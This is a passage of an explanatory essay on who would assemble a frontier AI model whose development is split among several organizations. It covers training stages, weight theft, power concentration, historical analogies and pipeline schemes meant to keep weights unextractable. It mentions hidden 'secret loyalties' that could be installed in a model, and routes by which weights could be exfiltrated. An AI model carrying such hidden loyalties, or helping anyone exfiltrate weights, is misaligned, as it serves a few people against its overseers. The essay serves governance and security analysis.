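# The Integrator Problem in Dividing AI Development Among Many Organizations

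## What an integrator does in a divided AI project

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and a single company normally directs the development of each one. Some proposals would instead divide the work among many organizations so that none of them ends up with a complete capability. Each organization, or performer, would be paid to do one part of a larger research programme. Under compartmentalization, an old practice in secret work, each would also receive only the information its part requires. Someone must still turn the data, software, machines and test results into a working model, and that person, team or organization is the integrator. The integrator problem is that the integrator may end up with the complete capability that the project's designers wanted to keep from any one party.

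The integrator's work in a divided project begins with making the model itself. "Integrator" and "integration" are also used in AI for work that begins once a model exists. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026) applies "integrator" to people who fit a finished model into a company's invoices, approvals and staff routines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the field, lists "system integration" as the stage at which developers add a chat interface, web access and content filters to a trained model.

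### How developers make a frontier model

A trained model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that applies them to what the user types. Training adjusts the weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the necessary hardware can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the public knows little about how companies build their most advanced models. The fullest account of the whole sequence is *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. It documents six models, and the team published nearly everything. The largest model has 379 billion weights and competes with strong open models of its size, though it trails on expert-level science.

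Teams first gather text and code, remove duplicates and harmful material, and increasingly generate new text by machine. About 10 trillion of the tokens (word fragments) in the K2-Horizon pretraining data are synthetic. Meanwhile, engineers write the training code, which defines the model's internal structure and divides the computation among many chips. Training a leading model also requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips running for weeks or months, and some developers already rent them from outside firms.

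Pretraining brings data, code and compute together. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and the software adjusts the weights after each error, over trillions of tokens (15.1 trillion for the K2-Horizon flagship). Since pretraining uses most of the compute, the team made its main decisions beforehand. They set the learning rate (how far each error shifts the weights) with a rule fitted on models of several sizes, and chose the data mix based on predicted test scores for the full-size run. A shorter stage, midtraining, followed on 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material. It extended the length of text the model can handle from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens and introduced records of software agents at work.

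Post-training then adapts the model to particular uses. The K2-Horizon team trained five specialist versions of the midtrained model, one each for search, office-type knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Each version attempted tasks, a program scored the results, and training reinforced the successful attempts. The team then merged the five sets of weights into one model, which took a few minutes. Tests of the merged model revealed gaps, such as trouble with unfamiliar agent software, and the team did a last round of training on worked demonstrations to address these. All of post-training took 13.3 days.

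Evaluation runs throughout the project, and developers use its findings to change the data and training that come next. They deploy the finished model on servers and in products, where they monitor and update it.

### A project with five performers

Suppose a government pays five performers to build such a model, and an integrator to put their work together.

| Participant | What it delivers | What it must see |
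|---|---|---|
| Data | Cleaned and synthetic text, with a proposed mix | Source material, scores of trial models trained on different mixes, and the test questions it has to remove from the text |
| Code | Model design and training software | Details of the chips, samples of the data, error curves and crashes from trial runs |
| Compute | Chips, power, networks, technicians | Size and timing of jobs; in an ordinary data center, also whatever sits in the machines' memory |
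| Post-training | Practice tasks, checking programs, demonstrations, adjusted weights | The pretrained weights, or a remote way to train them, plus test results |
| Evaluation | Scores and descriptions of failures | The model's answers at every stage, though not its weights |
| Integrator | The working model | Every delivery above, and how each one changes the results of the others |

The integrator settles the final mix of data, launches the pretraining run, hands the model over for post-training, and reads the test reports. This work resembles scheduling, but finding out why a model does badly is harder. If the model goes off course partway through long programming tasks, the cause might be its training text, the length of the passages it trained on, a checking program that rewarded the wrong thing, or a bug. Each performer has component knowledge, meaning it knows how its own part works,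 and each can honestly report that its part is fine.

Some direct evidence suggests that a part is hard to judge alone. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) describes a midtraining recipe for two Nemotron models. Midtraining the smaller one on 500 billion tokens raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, from 60.7 to 64.5, with identical fine-tuning afterwards. But measurements taken before fine-tuning did not correlate reliably with the results after it, so the team gave each candidate a short, fixed round of fine-tuning and judged the result. A data performer that never sees post-training would have no dependable way of knowing whether its data was good. Someone has to combine the parts to find out, and whoever does so learns from each run which changes matter.

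Access to the weights follows a different pattern. In the plain version of the example, the integrator is one of three parties that can come away with a complete copy. The other two are the compute performer, whose machines hold the weights throughout, and the post-training performer, which has to change them. The data, code and evaluation performers fit a point Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on protecting AI models, made in AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025), that most work inside AI companies does not require direct read access to the full model's weights.

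Splitting post-training further would make matters worse. Each of the five K2-Horizon specialists was the whole model with a different emphasis, so assigning one specialty to each of five performers would create five more complete copies of the model.

All of this is division by function, in which participants do different kinds of work on one model that ends up whole. The model itself can also be divided. The K2-Horizon flagship passes its calculations through 61 layers in sequence, and in principle separate organizations could each keep a block of layers on their own machines, so that nobody could run the model without the rest. Methods for keeping weights apart in this way exist, with their own drawbacks and leaks. A project can adopt either kind of division without the other, but one divided only by function still produces a single file that somebody stores, however strict its compartments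 are.

Open-source AI projects already divide work by function. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues (2025), in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, interviewed developers from 14 open language-model projects and sorted the collaboration into models, data, software, evaluation, compute and community. Participation was narrow and selective in the early stages and widened after release. The most ambitious case they describe is the BigScience Workshop, in which over 1,000 contributors from 250 organizations developed the BLOOM model. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, coordinated the work, and the French government subsidized the supercomputer time. Because the project's purpose was to give the model away, Hugging Face could not keep it for itself. BigScience is therefore evidence that many organizations can divide the work, but much weaker evidence about whether a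 coordinator can be trusted with a secret model.

### What the integrator can hold

An integrator can hold the finished weights, the knowledge needed to produce them again, and the authority to decide what goes into them. The same people often hold all three, so it is easy to treat them as one thing.

Comparisons with other engineered systems are weakest for the weights, because an integrator can deliver all of them and still keep a complete copy. A contractor that delivers a missile no longer has it. A stolen bomb leaves its owner with one fewer, and making another takes more plutonium or enriched uranium. Copying weights leaves the original in place. The weights of the K2-Horizon flagship fill 758 gigabytes, about a twenty-eighth of the 21.6 terabytes of released training data. They would fit on one ordinary drive and cross a ten-gigabit network link in about ten minutes. The *International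 AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, while copying the result costs almost nothing. The comparison still holds in part, because a large model needs a multi-chip server to run at all and a great many of them to serve a country or an army, so a thief without chips would gain little from the weights.

Architectural knowledge means knowing how the parts of the whole project fit together and affect one another, not just the layout of the neural network, which engineers also call its architecture. For example, on two of its smaller models, the K2-Horizon team found that the coding specialist did better when it started from a version already trained in mathematics. On the smallest model, a round of mathematics training destroyed the variety in the model's outputs, so the team had to alternate mathematics with coding.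 The team learned these facts by combining the parts and observing the results, and no specification would have contained them beforehand.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), which drew on interviews with more than 100 specialists, reports that researchers at leading companies commonly believe some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. The estimate relies on insiders' accounts, although Harris and Harris also give a public example, three fairly simple techniques that the Chinese company DeepSeek used to cut its computing needs. But the K2-Horizon release includes 17 code repositories and 58 logged training runs, which suggests that someone who left with one good idea would still have plenty to rediscover. Senior staff who left an integrator would take many ideas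 with them, along with a sense of which ones do not work.

Authority is the power to decide which data the model learns from, which behavior post-training rewards, whose instructions the model puts first and when a run may start. Its use leaves the least evidence. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) raises the possibility of "secret loyalties", hidden dispositions in a model to serve particular people, and argues that a single project could probably install them more easily because fewer outside experts could expose them. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or exceeds people at every kind of intellectual task.) In the five-performer example, the integrator is well placed to install such loyalties because it alone approves everything that enters the final model.

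A remedy for one of these holdings can leave the other two unchanged. The project could lock the weights in a guarded data center under two-person control, which requires at least two authorized people to approve a sensitive action. The US National Security Agency adopted such a rule after Edward Snowden's leaks. This would stop a lone employee from copying the weights, but that employee could still resign and rebuild the model for someone else, and the integrator's managers would still decide what the next version learns. The project could instead keep replacing staff so that nobody comes to understand the whole, but someone could still copy the 758 gigabytes of weights without that understanding.

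Moving authority away from the integrator has the same limit. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a board of technical experts with legal power, granted by Congress, to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what models are allowed to do. The technical teams would still hold the weights and the knowledge, and a board that heard only what the integrator told it would have little real authority. Hastings-Woodhouse expects those teams to be the first to learn of any new danger, so the proposal also includes reporting duties, protected channels for dissent and an internal audit team.

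AI 2040's *Plan A*, a scenario by Thomas Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, would take the opposite approach, making all AI research public and letting dozens of companies reach the frontier. An integrator would then have no monopoly on knowing how to build a model, though it could still have the only copy of a particular model.

### Theft and misuse

Two fears lie behind the wish to divide the work, and the integrator is exposed to both.

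Outsiders might steal the capability. Harris and Harris argue that when a rival takes the weights of a model under development, the developer's lead in pretraining immediately falls to zero, or below zero if the rival adds its own discoveries. They also relay a former OpenAI researcher's account of a flaw that would have let any employee remove model weights from the company's servers undetected. This is one person's recollection, but a hurried organization might well have such a flaw. Dividing the project is an appealing defense because a spy inside the data performer gets only data. But the integrator undoes much of this benefit by collecting in one place what the spy would otherwise have to gather from five. Guarding the integrator is also not enough once the public can use the model, because a rival can train a smaller model to imitate the original's answers, a technique known as distillation.

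The other fear concerns the integrator itself. Even if nobody steals from the project and its AI obeys its operators, a few people still control it. Harris and Harris imagine a single person at a console launching crippling cyberattacks or mass persuasion campaigns without anyone else's approval. They expect the most advanced work to need fewer people as AI agents take over the research. The argument is stronger for more capable models. Control of an ordinary model brings mainly commercial advantage, while control of superintelligence, AI far better than people at nearly everything, might bring something close to political power. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, sees a version of this problem already in companies whose chief executives decide when to release models that others could use to cause harm. Gibbons compares this to the US president's sole authority to launch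 nuclear weapons, which many Americans also dislike.

The remedies for theft and misuse conflict. Letting very few people near the weights helps prevent theft, but guarding against misuse is a reason to have more people watching, from different organizations and with enough access to notice when something is wrong. Harris and Harris concede that security will keep the controlling group small, and that its small size is part of what makes it dangerous. An integrator has to resolve this conflict when it sets access rules.

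### Who proposes such projects

Most of the public debate is about whether governments should take charge of AI development, and only indirectly about how they would divide it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Harris and Harris favor preparing for a national project because they consider private companies too easy to spy on. From another political direction, *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) objects to leaving what it calls a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies, partly because such deep changes may need democratic consent, but expresses doubts about its feasibility.

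Opponents dispute the need for central management. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), says that every major technology prompts calls for it. Forethought thinks a single Western project would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, but stresses that this judgment is uncertain. Such a project might also attract more serious attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), expect rival states to sabotage any project that looks like a bid for dominance, by disrupting training runs or even striking data centers.

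Governments already spread AI money widely. The US Genesis Mission, which applies AI to scientific research, chose 278 projects with 342 participating institutions in July 2026, according to Huxiu's *美国正式启动创世纪计划* (2026). In Europe, a consortium named EUROPA, led by the Italian company Domyn, will build an open model in all 24 official EU languages, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). The competition called for a model with more than 400 billion parameters (weights), and its rules allowed consortia but required a private company to lead, according to Cineca's *AI-BOOST together with EuroHPC launches “Frontier AI grand challenge”*. European countries have also agreed on a joint public-private laboratory with over €1 billion in initial funding, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier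 research lab*. The European projects aim at technological independence, and none of them sets out to keep the complete model from its builders.

The case for dividing a frontier project so that nobody holds all of it has to combine ideas from both sides of the debate. It uses compartments, favored by those who fear spies, and several independent organizations that can check one another, an idea from those who fear concentrated power. This combination also has the drawbacks of both, because compartments slow research down and every additional organization is one more place to break into.

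Very little writing addresses who would assemble the parts of a divided AI project, and almost none of it calls that role an integrator. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, still lists as open the broader questions of what the leadership of a US national AI project should look like and whether it would contain several distinct projects or a single large one. The most relevant material comes from programmes that built bombs, missiles and satellites from parts made by others, beginning with the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and from AI papers written to solve other problems.

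## The view that whoever assembles the system holds all of it

The most pessimistic view is that no project can divide the integrator's role, because whoever makes the parts work together has to understand them all. Support for this view comes from studies of companies that make complicated machines, and from two American government programmes, one that brought the parts together in one place and one that tried to avoid doing so.

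### Knowing the parts and knowing the whole

*Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) introduced the distinction between component and architectural knowledge to explain why experienced companies sometimes fail at what looks like a small change to their own product. Xerox pioneered the plain-paper copier, but it took almost eight years to answer the smaller machines that competitors brought out in the mid-1970s, and it lost half its market share in that time. The smaller copiers contained little new science. Xerox knew the parts well but had trouble with the new ways they interacted.

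Their running example is a room fan. A company that makes large ceiling fans already understands blades, motors and controls, so it has nearly all the component knowledge it needs to make a portable fan. But in a portable fan, motor size, blade size and airflow trade off in new ways, and the weight of the housing starts to affect how well the blade works. The company has to relearn how the parts affect one another.

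For a divided project, the most important part of the theory is who holds the architectural knowledge. Henderson and Clark argue that once a design has settled, engineers stop debating how to arrange the parts, and the arrangement becomes built into their habits. In a company that makes fans, the motor and blade groups report to the same supervisor and meet every week because their parts affect each other. The people designing the controls ask about the motor's torque and ignore what the motor is made of. An engineer who has to make the fan quieter looks first at the fit between motor and housing, since that worked last time. Much of this knowledge is never written down. One carmaker's engineers had a method for designing hoods that had always worked with ordinary steel, though nobody could say exactly why. When they used it with a new, stronger steel, the hood shook with the engine's vibrations.

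The main evidence is a two-year study of photolithographic aligners, machines that hold a patterned mask over a silicon wafer and shine light through it to print circuits. Henderson and Clark collected costs and sales for every aligner project from 1962 to 1986 and interviewed more than a hundred people. Four times, a rearrangement of mostly familiar parts produced a new generation of machines, and each time a newcomer took the lead.

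Kasper Instruments had about half the market for contact aligners in 1973. In these machines the mask touches the wafer, which can damage both. A proximity aligner avoids this by holding the mask slightly above the wafer. The mechanism that sets the gap, a minor part of the older machine, then becomes critical, and its accuracy depends on how it fits with the parts around it. Kasper offered a proximity setting on its existing design. When customers complained about accuracy, Kasper blamed errors in their wafer processing, the usual cause with contact aligners. Its engineers then examined Canon's rival machine, which had a redesigned gap mechanism, and concluded that Canon had copied theirs. Canon went on to take 67 percent of all proximity aligner sales, compared with 8 percent for Kasper. Kasper left the industry in 1981, but it also had manufacturing troubles and several changes of management,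 so the theory explains only part of its fall.

The failure of GCA, a later market leader, looks more like what could happen in a compartmentalized project. GCA organized its engineers by component, and they were skilled enough to push each component to its limits. Nikon beat GCA by changing how the optical system fitted into the rest of the machine. Hardly anyone at GCA was responsible for understanding that kind of change, and even after the company recognized the threat, it struggled to work out what Nikon had done.

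If good specialists inside one company could not work out a rival's architecture from a finished machine, five AI performers who pooled their parts would probably not learn how to build the next model either. The integrator would, because every question about how one part affects another passes through it. This supports the pessimistic view, but Henderson and Clark studied products that a single organization designed and made, and in their account the knowledge lies in working relationships across the organization rather than with a person at the center. It also goes out of date, as Kasper discovered. Tuna (2019), in *Architectural knowledge generation*, describes companies building up their picture of a whole system over time, starting from specific functions. An integrator on the first day of a project therefore knows little that the performers do not. It learns the whole by doing the job,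 so a project's designers cannot avoid the problem just by choosing an integrator who starts out ignorant.

### Why companies understand parts they do not make

Research on aircraft engines suggests that an integrator cannot rely for long on architectural knowledge alone and leave the insides of each part to its maker. Brusoni, Prencipe and Pavitt (2001), in *Knowledge specialization, organizational coupling, and the boundaries of the firm*, argue that deciding to buy a part is different from deciding to stop understanding it. They give two reasons why a company should keep up its knowledge of parts it doesn't make. The technologies in a complex product improve at different speeds, so a part that matched its neighbors a few years ago may no longer match them. Parts also interact in ways that nobody predicted, and someone then has to know enough about several of them to find the cause.

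The external gearbox of a jet engine shows what happens to companies that ignore this advice. *Change, Coordination, and Capabilities* (Prencipe, 2004) compares the three manufacturers that together hold about 90 percent of the market for large turbofan engines, which it calls A, B and C. The gearbox should have been easy to hand over to a supplier, because its technologies had been stable for twenty years, engineers understood its connection to the engine, and specialist suppliers were very good at making it. But the Boeing 777 needed engines with far more thrust than any before. Company A developed its new gearbox in partnership with a long-standing supplier, and the two put their teams in the same place. Company B used a supplier inside its own industrial group, and Company C bought a gearbox under an ordinary contract.

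The gearboxes of A and C failed in service, while B's engine performed well. In 1997 one fault grounded the Airbus A330s of Cathay Pacific and Dragonair, and another led an airline to suspend transatlantic flights. Prencipe argues that A and C had stopped investing in gearbox knowledge once their suppliers took over the work, and so could not cope with effects that appeared only at the new size. C's technical director agreed: "We kept outsourcing gearboxes, and we have lost the ability to integrate them!" Between 1987 and 1996, A and C also patented less in gearbox technology than their overall patenting would lead one to expect, while B became more specialized in it. Three companies are a small sample, and B may have been lucky, but the case counts against the idea that a clean interface makes an integrator's wider knowledge unnecessary. The interface had been clean for years but stopped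 being enough when the engine got much bigger, and AI developers also make their systems much bigger from time to time.

A company can understand components that it does not make. Company C did not design or manufacture any component of its digital engine controls, but it took out patents on how the components fit together, on what the system does and on the physical parts. It also wrote the core software that governs the engine. Prencipe (2000) argued that engine makers need this depth of knowledge to specify, test and integrate parts that others build. Brusoni (2001), in *Managing Knowledge in Loosely Coupled Networks*, gives a similar example from hard disks. Fujitsu bought components from other companies, as its competitors did, but continued its own research on whole drives and their materials. When a new type of read head disrupted the standard design, Fujitsu adapted best.

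Mukai (2014), in *Technological Change from Analog to Digital*, disputes part of the history behind this research. Brusoni and colleagues link looser ties between engine makers and control suppliers to the arrival of digital controls in the early 1980s. Mukai points out that digital technology had been gradually adopted during the supposedly analog period, and that improvements had always alternated between engines and their controls. This weakens the explanation of why the industry reorganized when it did. It does less to weaken the claim that integrators need deep knowledge of the parts they buy, because the gearbox failures support that claim independently.

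In the five-performer AI project, then, the integrator would need to understand how the data performer's deliveries were made. It would need people who know how to clean text and how a filter can go wrong, and others with similar knowledge of chips and checking programs. Architectural knowledge thus involves a good deal of component knowledge, which is the best theoretical support for the claim that the integrator ends up with everything.

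### Los Alamos

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, is the most famous attempt to divide secret technical work. Its head, General Leslie Groves, separated both the sites and the people within them. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), workers learned only what their jobs required and could discuss those jobs only with designated supervisors. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

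The parts of the project came together at Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that designed the bomb. Groves wanted it to be the most secure site of all, and at first he planned to put its scientists in uniform. He backed down when many of the prospective recruits of the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, objected. Oppenheimer held that scientists had to be able to talk freely inside the laboratory, and in return he accepted a very tight barrier to the outside. The Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security* describes this bargain. A fence nine and a half feet high, with alarms and 159 floodlights, surrounded the technical area. Censors read the mail, and for much of the war residents could leave the vicinity only in an emergency.

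Inside the laboratory, Oppenheimer's rules on sharing information were loose. By June 1943, people could read a document if it would help them work more effectively, or if knowing the secret would make it easier for them to keep. Division leaders could give a cleared person general access with a written recommendation. The laboratory did not regulate conversation, beyond urging people to think before they spoke. It also set up a technical colloquium, which soon met weekly and helped connect the separate groups.

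Groves complained that the colloquium involved too much discussion of the project as a whole. Oppenheimer replied that it was good for morale and, by the museum's account, also insisted that the physicists needed it. They compromised by admitting scientists on the staff but not technicians and other non-staff. Groves continued to forbid discussion of engineering details from Oak Ridge, the uranium site in Tennessee, and from the Met Lab, the Chicago laboratory that worked on producing material for the bomb. He also banned talk of production schedules. The Department of Energy calls this information vital to Los Alamos. People designing a bomb need to know how much uranium or plutonium they will get and when.

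So even Groves, who believed in compartments more than almost anyone, relaxed the rules where the parts came together, and the restrictions he kept there hindered the work. This is strong evidence for the pessimistic view, because the project had very able people, a huge budget and every reason to keep its secrets.

The drawback was that a spy at Los Alamos could learn far more than a spy elsewhere. Two scientists there were working for the Soviet Union, neither aware of the other. Klaus Fuchs, a member of the nineteen-person British mission, passed on detailed information about the design of atomic weapons. Theodore Hall, the youngest scientist at the laboratory, supplied data on implosion (the use of explosives to crush the bomb's core) and other parts of the design. Hall's material confirmed and added to what Fuchs had given, which must have helped the Soviets decide whether to believe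 either man. The compromise over the colloquium had let in scientists like them, but it is hard to tell whether the colloquium itself did much harm, because each could have learned a great deal from the daily work around him.

The compartments did limit what anyone could have stolen from other sites. A construction worker or junior engineer at Oak Ridge could describe a job, a building and perhaps a piece of machinery. The physicist Edward Teller recalled in *Seven Hours of Reminiscences* (1983) that even Arthur Compton, who led the Chicago laboratory, and Ernest Lawrence, who led isotope separation at Berkeley, had incomplete information about the mechanics of the bomb. A spy in Compton's office might have taken valuable material about how to make plutonium, but not a complete bomb design, because Compton did not have one.

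Groves's remaining restrictions also gave some protection if another country obtained the bomb design from Los Alamos. That country would still have to produce uranium or plutonium on an industrial scale, and Groves kept the engineering of the American plants out of discussion at Los Alamos. An AI project has no equivalent safeguard if its integrator stores the finished weights, because they already contain the work of the data, code and post-training performers.

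Teller also describes how understanding the whole system could give someone influence over its use. In the late spring of 1945, Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Oppenheimer advised the government on whether to drop the bomb on Japan without warning. By Teller's account, only Fermi and Oppenheimer understood how the bomb worked and what it would do, and only Oppenheimer favored immediate use. Compton and Lawrence preferred to demonstrate it first, but they did not know enough about the mechanics to judge whether a demonstration was possible. On June 16 the panel unanimously recommended use without warning. Teller was writing nearly four decades later about Oppenheimer, with whom he had disagreed over much else, and Compton and Lawrence may have had other reasons to give in. Still, it is hard to argue about using a weapon with the only people who know what it can do. An AI integrator that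 advised a government on when to deploy a model would have the same advantage over the other performers.

### A satellite programme with nobody in the lead

At Los Alamos, one very successful project had a central place where its parts met, but this example cannot show what would have happened without one. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, later ran a programme that comes closer to testing this.

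System F6 aimed to replace a single large satellite with a cluster of small ones that would fly in formation, exchange data wirelessly and share the work. In 2009 DARPA gave Orbital Sciences, an established space company, a one-year, $75 million contract to develop the mission. DARPA later terminated the contract and reorganized the programme. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that the agency would hold a separate competition for each technical component, hoping to attract universities and small businesses as well as large space companies. The winners would integrate their work by developing common standards and open-source software together. In effect, DARPA expected shared interfaces to do most of what an integrator does.

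DARPA planned to demonstrate System F6 in orbit in 2014, then delayed the demonstration to 2015, and canceled the programme in May 2013. Brad Tousley, who ran the DARPA office responsible, told SpaceNews that one reason was the lack of an overall integrator to pull the mission together. The work had gone to several small companies and universities, none of which had the leading role. DARPA had spent about $226 million on System F6 from 2006 through 2012 and had budgeted another $48 million for 2013.

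Tousley gave several other reasons. Software was late, some contractors had performed poorly, and the Defense Department had no clear business case for satellites of this kind. The demonstration also had no ordinary mission such as taking pictures, so the cluster would have done little except pass data around. Any of these problems might have ended the programme even with an integrator. Tousley had taken over the office only that January and could not explain why his predecessors had chosen a structure without a leader, so his diagnosis is that of a newcomer deciding which inherited projects to drop. DARPA also expects many of its projects to fail.

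The case is weaker still because DARPA had first put one company in charge of the mission, and that arrangement also ended early. The idea may have failed both times because it was hard, or because nobody needed it badly enough. System F6 is still an example of an experienced agency that expected standards to take the place of an integrator, and an official who looked at the result noticed the gap. Emergent Space Systems, which had a $6.7 million contract for software to keep the satellites close together without colliding, expected to finish its work and saw uses for it on other spacecraft. One would expect a project without an integrator to end roughly this way, with some good components but no system.

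### How much an integrator has to know

Two people could claim to know the whole Manhattan Project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History calls Groves the only person knowledgeable about the entire project and says he controlled its pace, priorities and direction. Teller remembered Oppenheimer as knowing in detail what was happening in every part of Los Alamos. Both descriptions can be true, because Groves could see every site and decide what each should do next, but he could not have designed a bomb. Oppenheimer led the people who could, but Groves kept other sites' engineering details and production schedules out of their discussions. Even a project with one commander and one central laboratory split its overall knowledge between a manager and a scientist, and the several hundred specialists under them each understood some part better than either man did.

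Modern engineering data also favor wide knowledge over complete knowledge. In *Authority in the Age of Modularity*, Brusoni (2003) studied the design of chemical plants, work that owners once did largely themselves and increasingly leave to engineering contractors. A consulting firm supplied results from more than three thousand projects carried out between 1985 and 1997, each costing over $5 million. Projects in which contractors had full responsibility from the earliest stages, with almost no input from the owner, performed worst on measures such as cost overruns and startup time. Projects that owners ran alone did not do especially well either. The best results came from joint teams in which contractors arrived early and the side with the relevant expertise led.

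Brusoni explains this by describing how engineers solve design problems. Somebody has to break a large problem into smaller ones, which can be done in many ways. Engineers can only find out whether a particular division works by trying to solve some of the pieces, so they go back and forth between the two tasks many times. Whoever divides the problem therefore needs some knowledge of the pieces, and the people working on those pieces affect how it should be divided. An AI project would face the same difficulty before it hired its first performer, because choosing a list of performers involves guessing how the problem divides.

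But the owners who did this well did not know everything. They kept their own experts on the most difficult steps, such as reactions, catalysts and separation, so that they could step in when contractors got stuck. They needed to know much less about ordinary equipment. One engineer told Brusoni that it was enough to know the range of conditions in which a module would work, without knowing in detail how it worked. Authority shifted between owners and contractors depending on the problem, because no single person or organization had all the relevant knowledge.

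How far an AI integrator could copy these owners depends on how quickly the parts change and how predictably they interact. In Brusoni's (2001) scheme, a product with stable technology and predictable connections, such as a personal computer, needs no integrator with special knowledge, because the final producer can buy standard parts and fit them together. When the technology changes fast and the parts interact unpredictably, the work tends to stay inside one company or a tight group of long-term suppliers. When only one of these difficulties is present, a network of separate companies can do the work if a well-informed integrator leads it. Frontier AI now looks closest to the case where both are present. Its methods change within months, and the K2-Horizon team learned how some of its training stages affected one another only by combining them. Better modular design might move AI toward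 an easier case, but a project starting today would have to plan for both difficulties.

An integrator for a divided AI project would therefore need broad expertise, with more depth in whichever parts cause the most trouble, and could spread that expertise over a team in which nobody knows everything. But someone who knows only part of a project can still leak valuable information. Fuchs did not know everything about the Manhattan Project, but what he knew was very useful to the Soviet Union.

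## The view that the model can be divided so that nobody holds it

An integrator can understand a whole project without having a copy of the model. On this view, separate organizations should each run some of the model's layers. Someone will still coordinate the work and learn how the parts interact, but the weights stay divided throughout training and use.

In the five-performer project, each performer would run about a fifth of the model's layers on its own machines, in addition to its usual job. For the K2-Horizon flagship, each would hold 12 or 13 of the 61 layers, or roughly 150 of the 758 gigabytes. The post-training performer would send its practice tasks through everyone's machines in turn and would never receive the whole model. The layers have to run on physically separate machines owned by different performers, because a compute performer that owned all the machines could collect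 every piece.

### Training in stages

A pipeline stage is a consecutive block of a model's layers that runs on its own machines. The first stage turns text into a table of intermediate numbers, called activations, and sends it to the second. The activations pass through each stage in turn until the last one predicts the next token. The last stage then computes how its own weights should change and how the activations it received should have differed. It sends only the second result back to the previous stage, which repeats the process. Each stage can therefore update its own weights without access to the other stages' weights.

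AI companies routinely use pipelines inside their own data centers. In *Unextractable Protocol Models*, Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues (2026) adapt them for participants who don't trust one another. Their company, Pluralis Research, wants many contributors to train a model together and share its income, which works only if none of them can leave with a copy. They cite a public run from 2025 that trained a model with 7.5 billion weights in pipeline stages over the internet, so this kind of training is feasible, at least well below frontier scale.

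Splitting the model is not enough when participants come and go. Someone who holds stage 3 today can leave, rejoin under another name and receive stage 4 tomorrow, and a patient attacker would eventually collect every stage. Unextractable Protocol Models are meant to prevent this by repeatedly changing the stages' weights in ways that cancel out, so the model behaves the same but stages collected at different times do not fit together.

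In a toy version with single numbers, the last operation in stage 1 multiplies by 6 and the first operation in stage 2 multiplies by 5, so together they multiply by 30. Stage 1 then doubles its number to 12 and stage 2 halves its number to 2.5, which keeps the product at 30. A little later, stage 1 triples its number to 36 and stage 2 divides its number by 3, giving 5/6, and the product is still 30. Someone who saved the 12 and later obtained the 5/6 would have a model that multiplies by 10 instead of 30.

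In a real model the numbers are matrices. Call the last weight matrix of one stage V and the first weight matrix of the next stage U. The first of the two stages generates a random invertible matrix T and sends it to its neighbor. They then replace their weights as follows:

V → VT and U → T⁻¹U

T and its inverse T⁻¹ cancel, so the two stages together compute exactly what they did before. Both holders then delete T. Each later step applies a new transform on top of the old ones, for as long as the model exists. An attacker with one stage from time t and its neighbor from a later time t′ lacks the product of all the transforms in between, which Long and colleagues call the bridge matrix. Whoever holds a stage at t′ has just received the latest transform, so that holder can still join pieces from two consecutive steps. Newcomers must therefore wait two steps before they receive a stage.

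The design of modern language models makes the scheme stronger. Nearly all of them consist of transformer layers, which have skip connections that add a layer's input to its output. The matrix on a skip connection depends on the transforms at both ends of the stage, so a stolen stage has to match both of its neighbors at once.

### Tests on small models

For most of their tests, Long and colleagues chose orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect the activations without stretching them. These matrices are easy to invert, and rounding errors build up slowly. With matrices that stretch some directions more than others, the errors can grow exponentially with the number of transforms.

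The team applied 10,000 transforms in a row to two finished models, Qwen 2.5 with 0.5 billion weights and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. At 32-bit precision the models' predictions barely changed. At the lower precisions that developers often use to save memory, rounding errors eventually ruined the models unless each stage also kept a high-precision copy of its own weights on disk and applied the transforms to that copy.

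Applying a new transform every 30 seconds made the Llama model answer about 3 percent more slowly and use 0.1 percent more bandwidth and 10 percent more GPU memory. The team also trained three sizes of GPT-2, an older language model, with a transform every 100 steps. This added 1.6 percent to training time and under 1 percent to memory use. The models learned as well as those trained without transforms. The smallest had a final error score of 3.27, compared with 3.28 without transforms.

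These drawbacks are small, but Long and colleagues simulated all the participants on a single machine. Real delays between organizations could be longer, and the K2-Horizon flagship has several hundred times as many weights as the largest model they tested. The method also restricts the choice of optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. It works with Muon, a newer optimizer, but not with Adam, for many years the standard choice. Adam keeps a running average of squared corrections, and squaring removes the signs that a transform would need.

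### The chance of collecting a matching set

Long and colleagues estimate how likely an attacker is to assemble a working model by leaving and rejoining. Let p be the attacker's share of all participating machines, R the number of copies of the pipeline that run in parallel, S the number of stages and T the number of time steps (a count here, unrelated to the matrix). A time step is the interval between two transforms, and the protocol assigns machines to stages at random. In one step the attacker gets some copy of a given stage with a probability of about pR, and over T steps this grows to about pRT. Without transforms, the chance of getting all S stages is roughly

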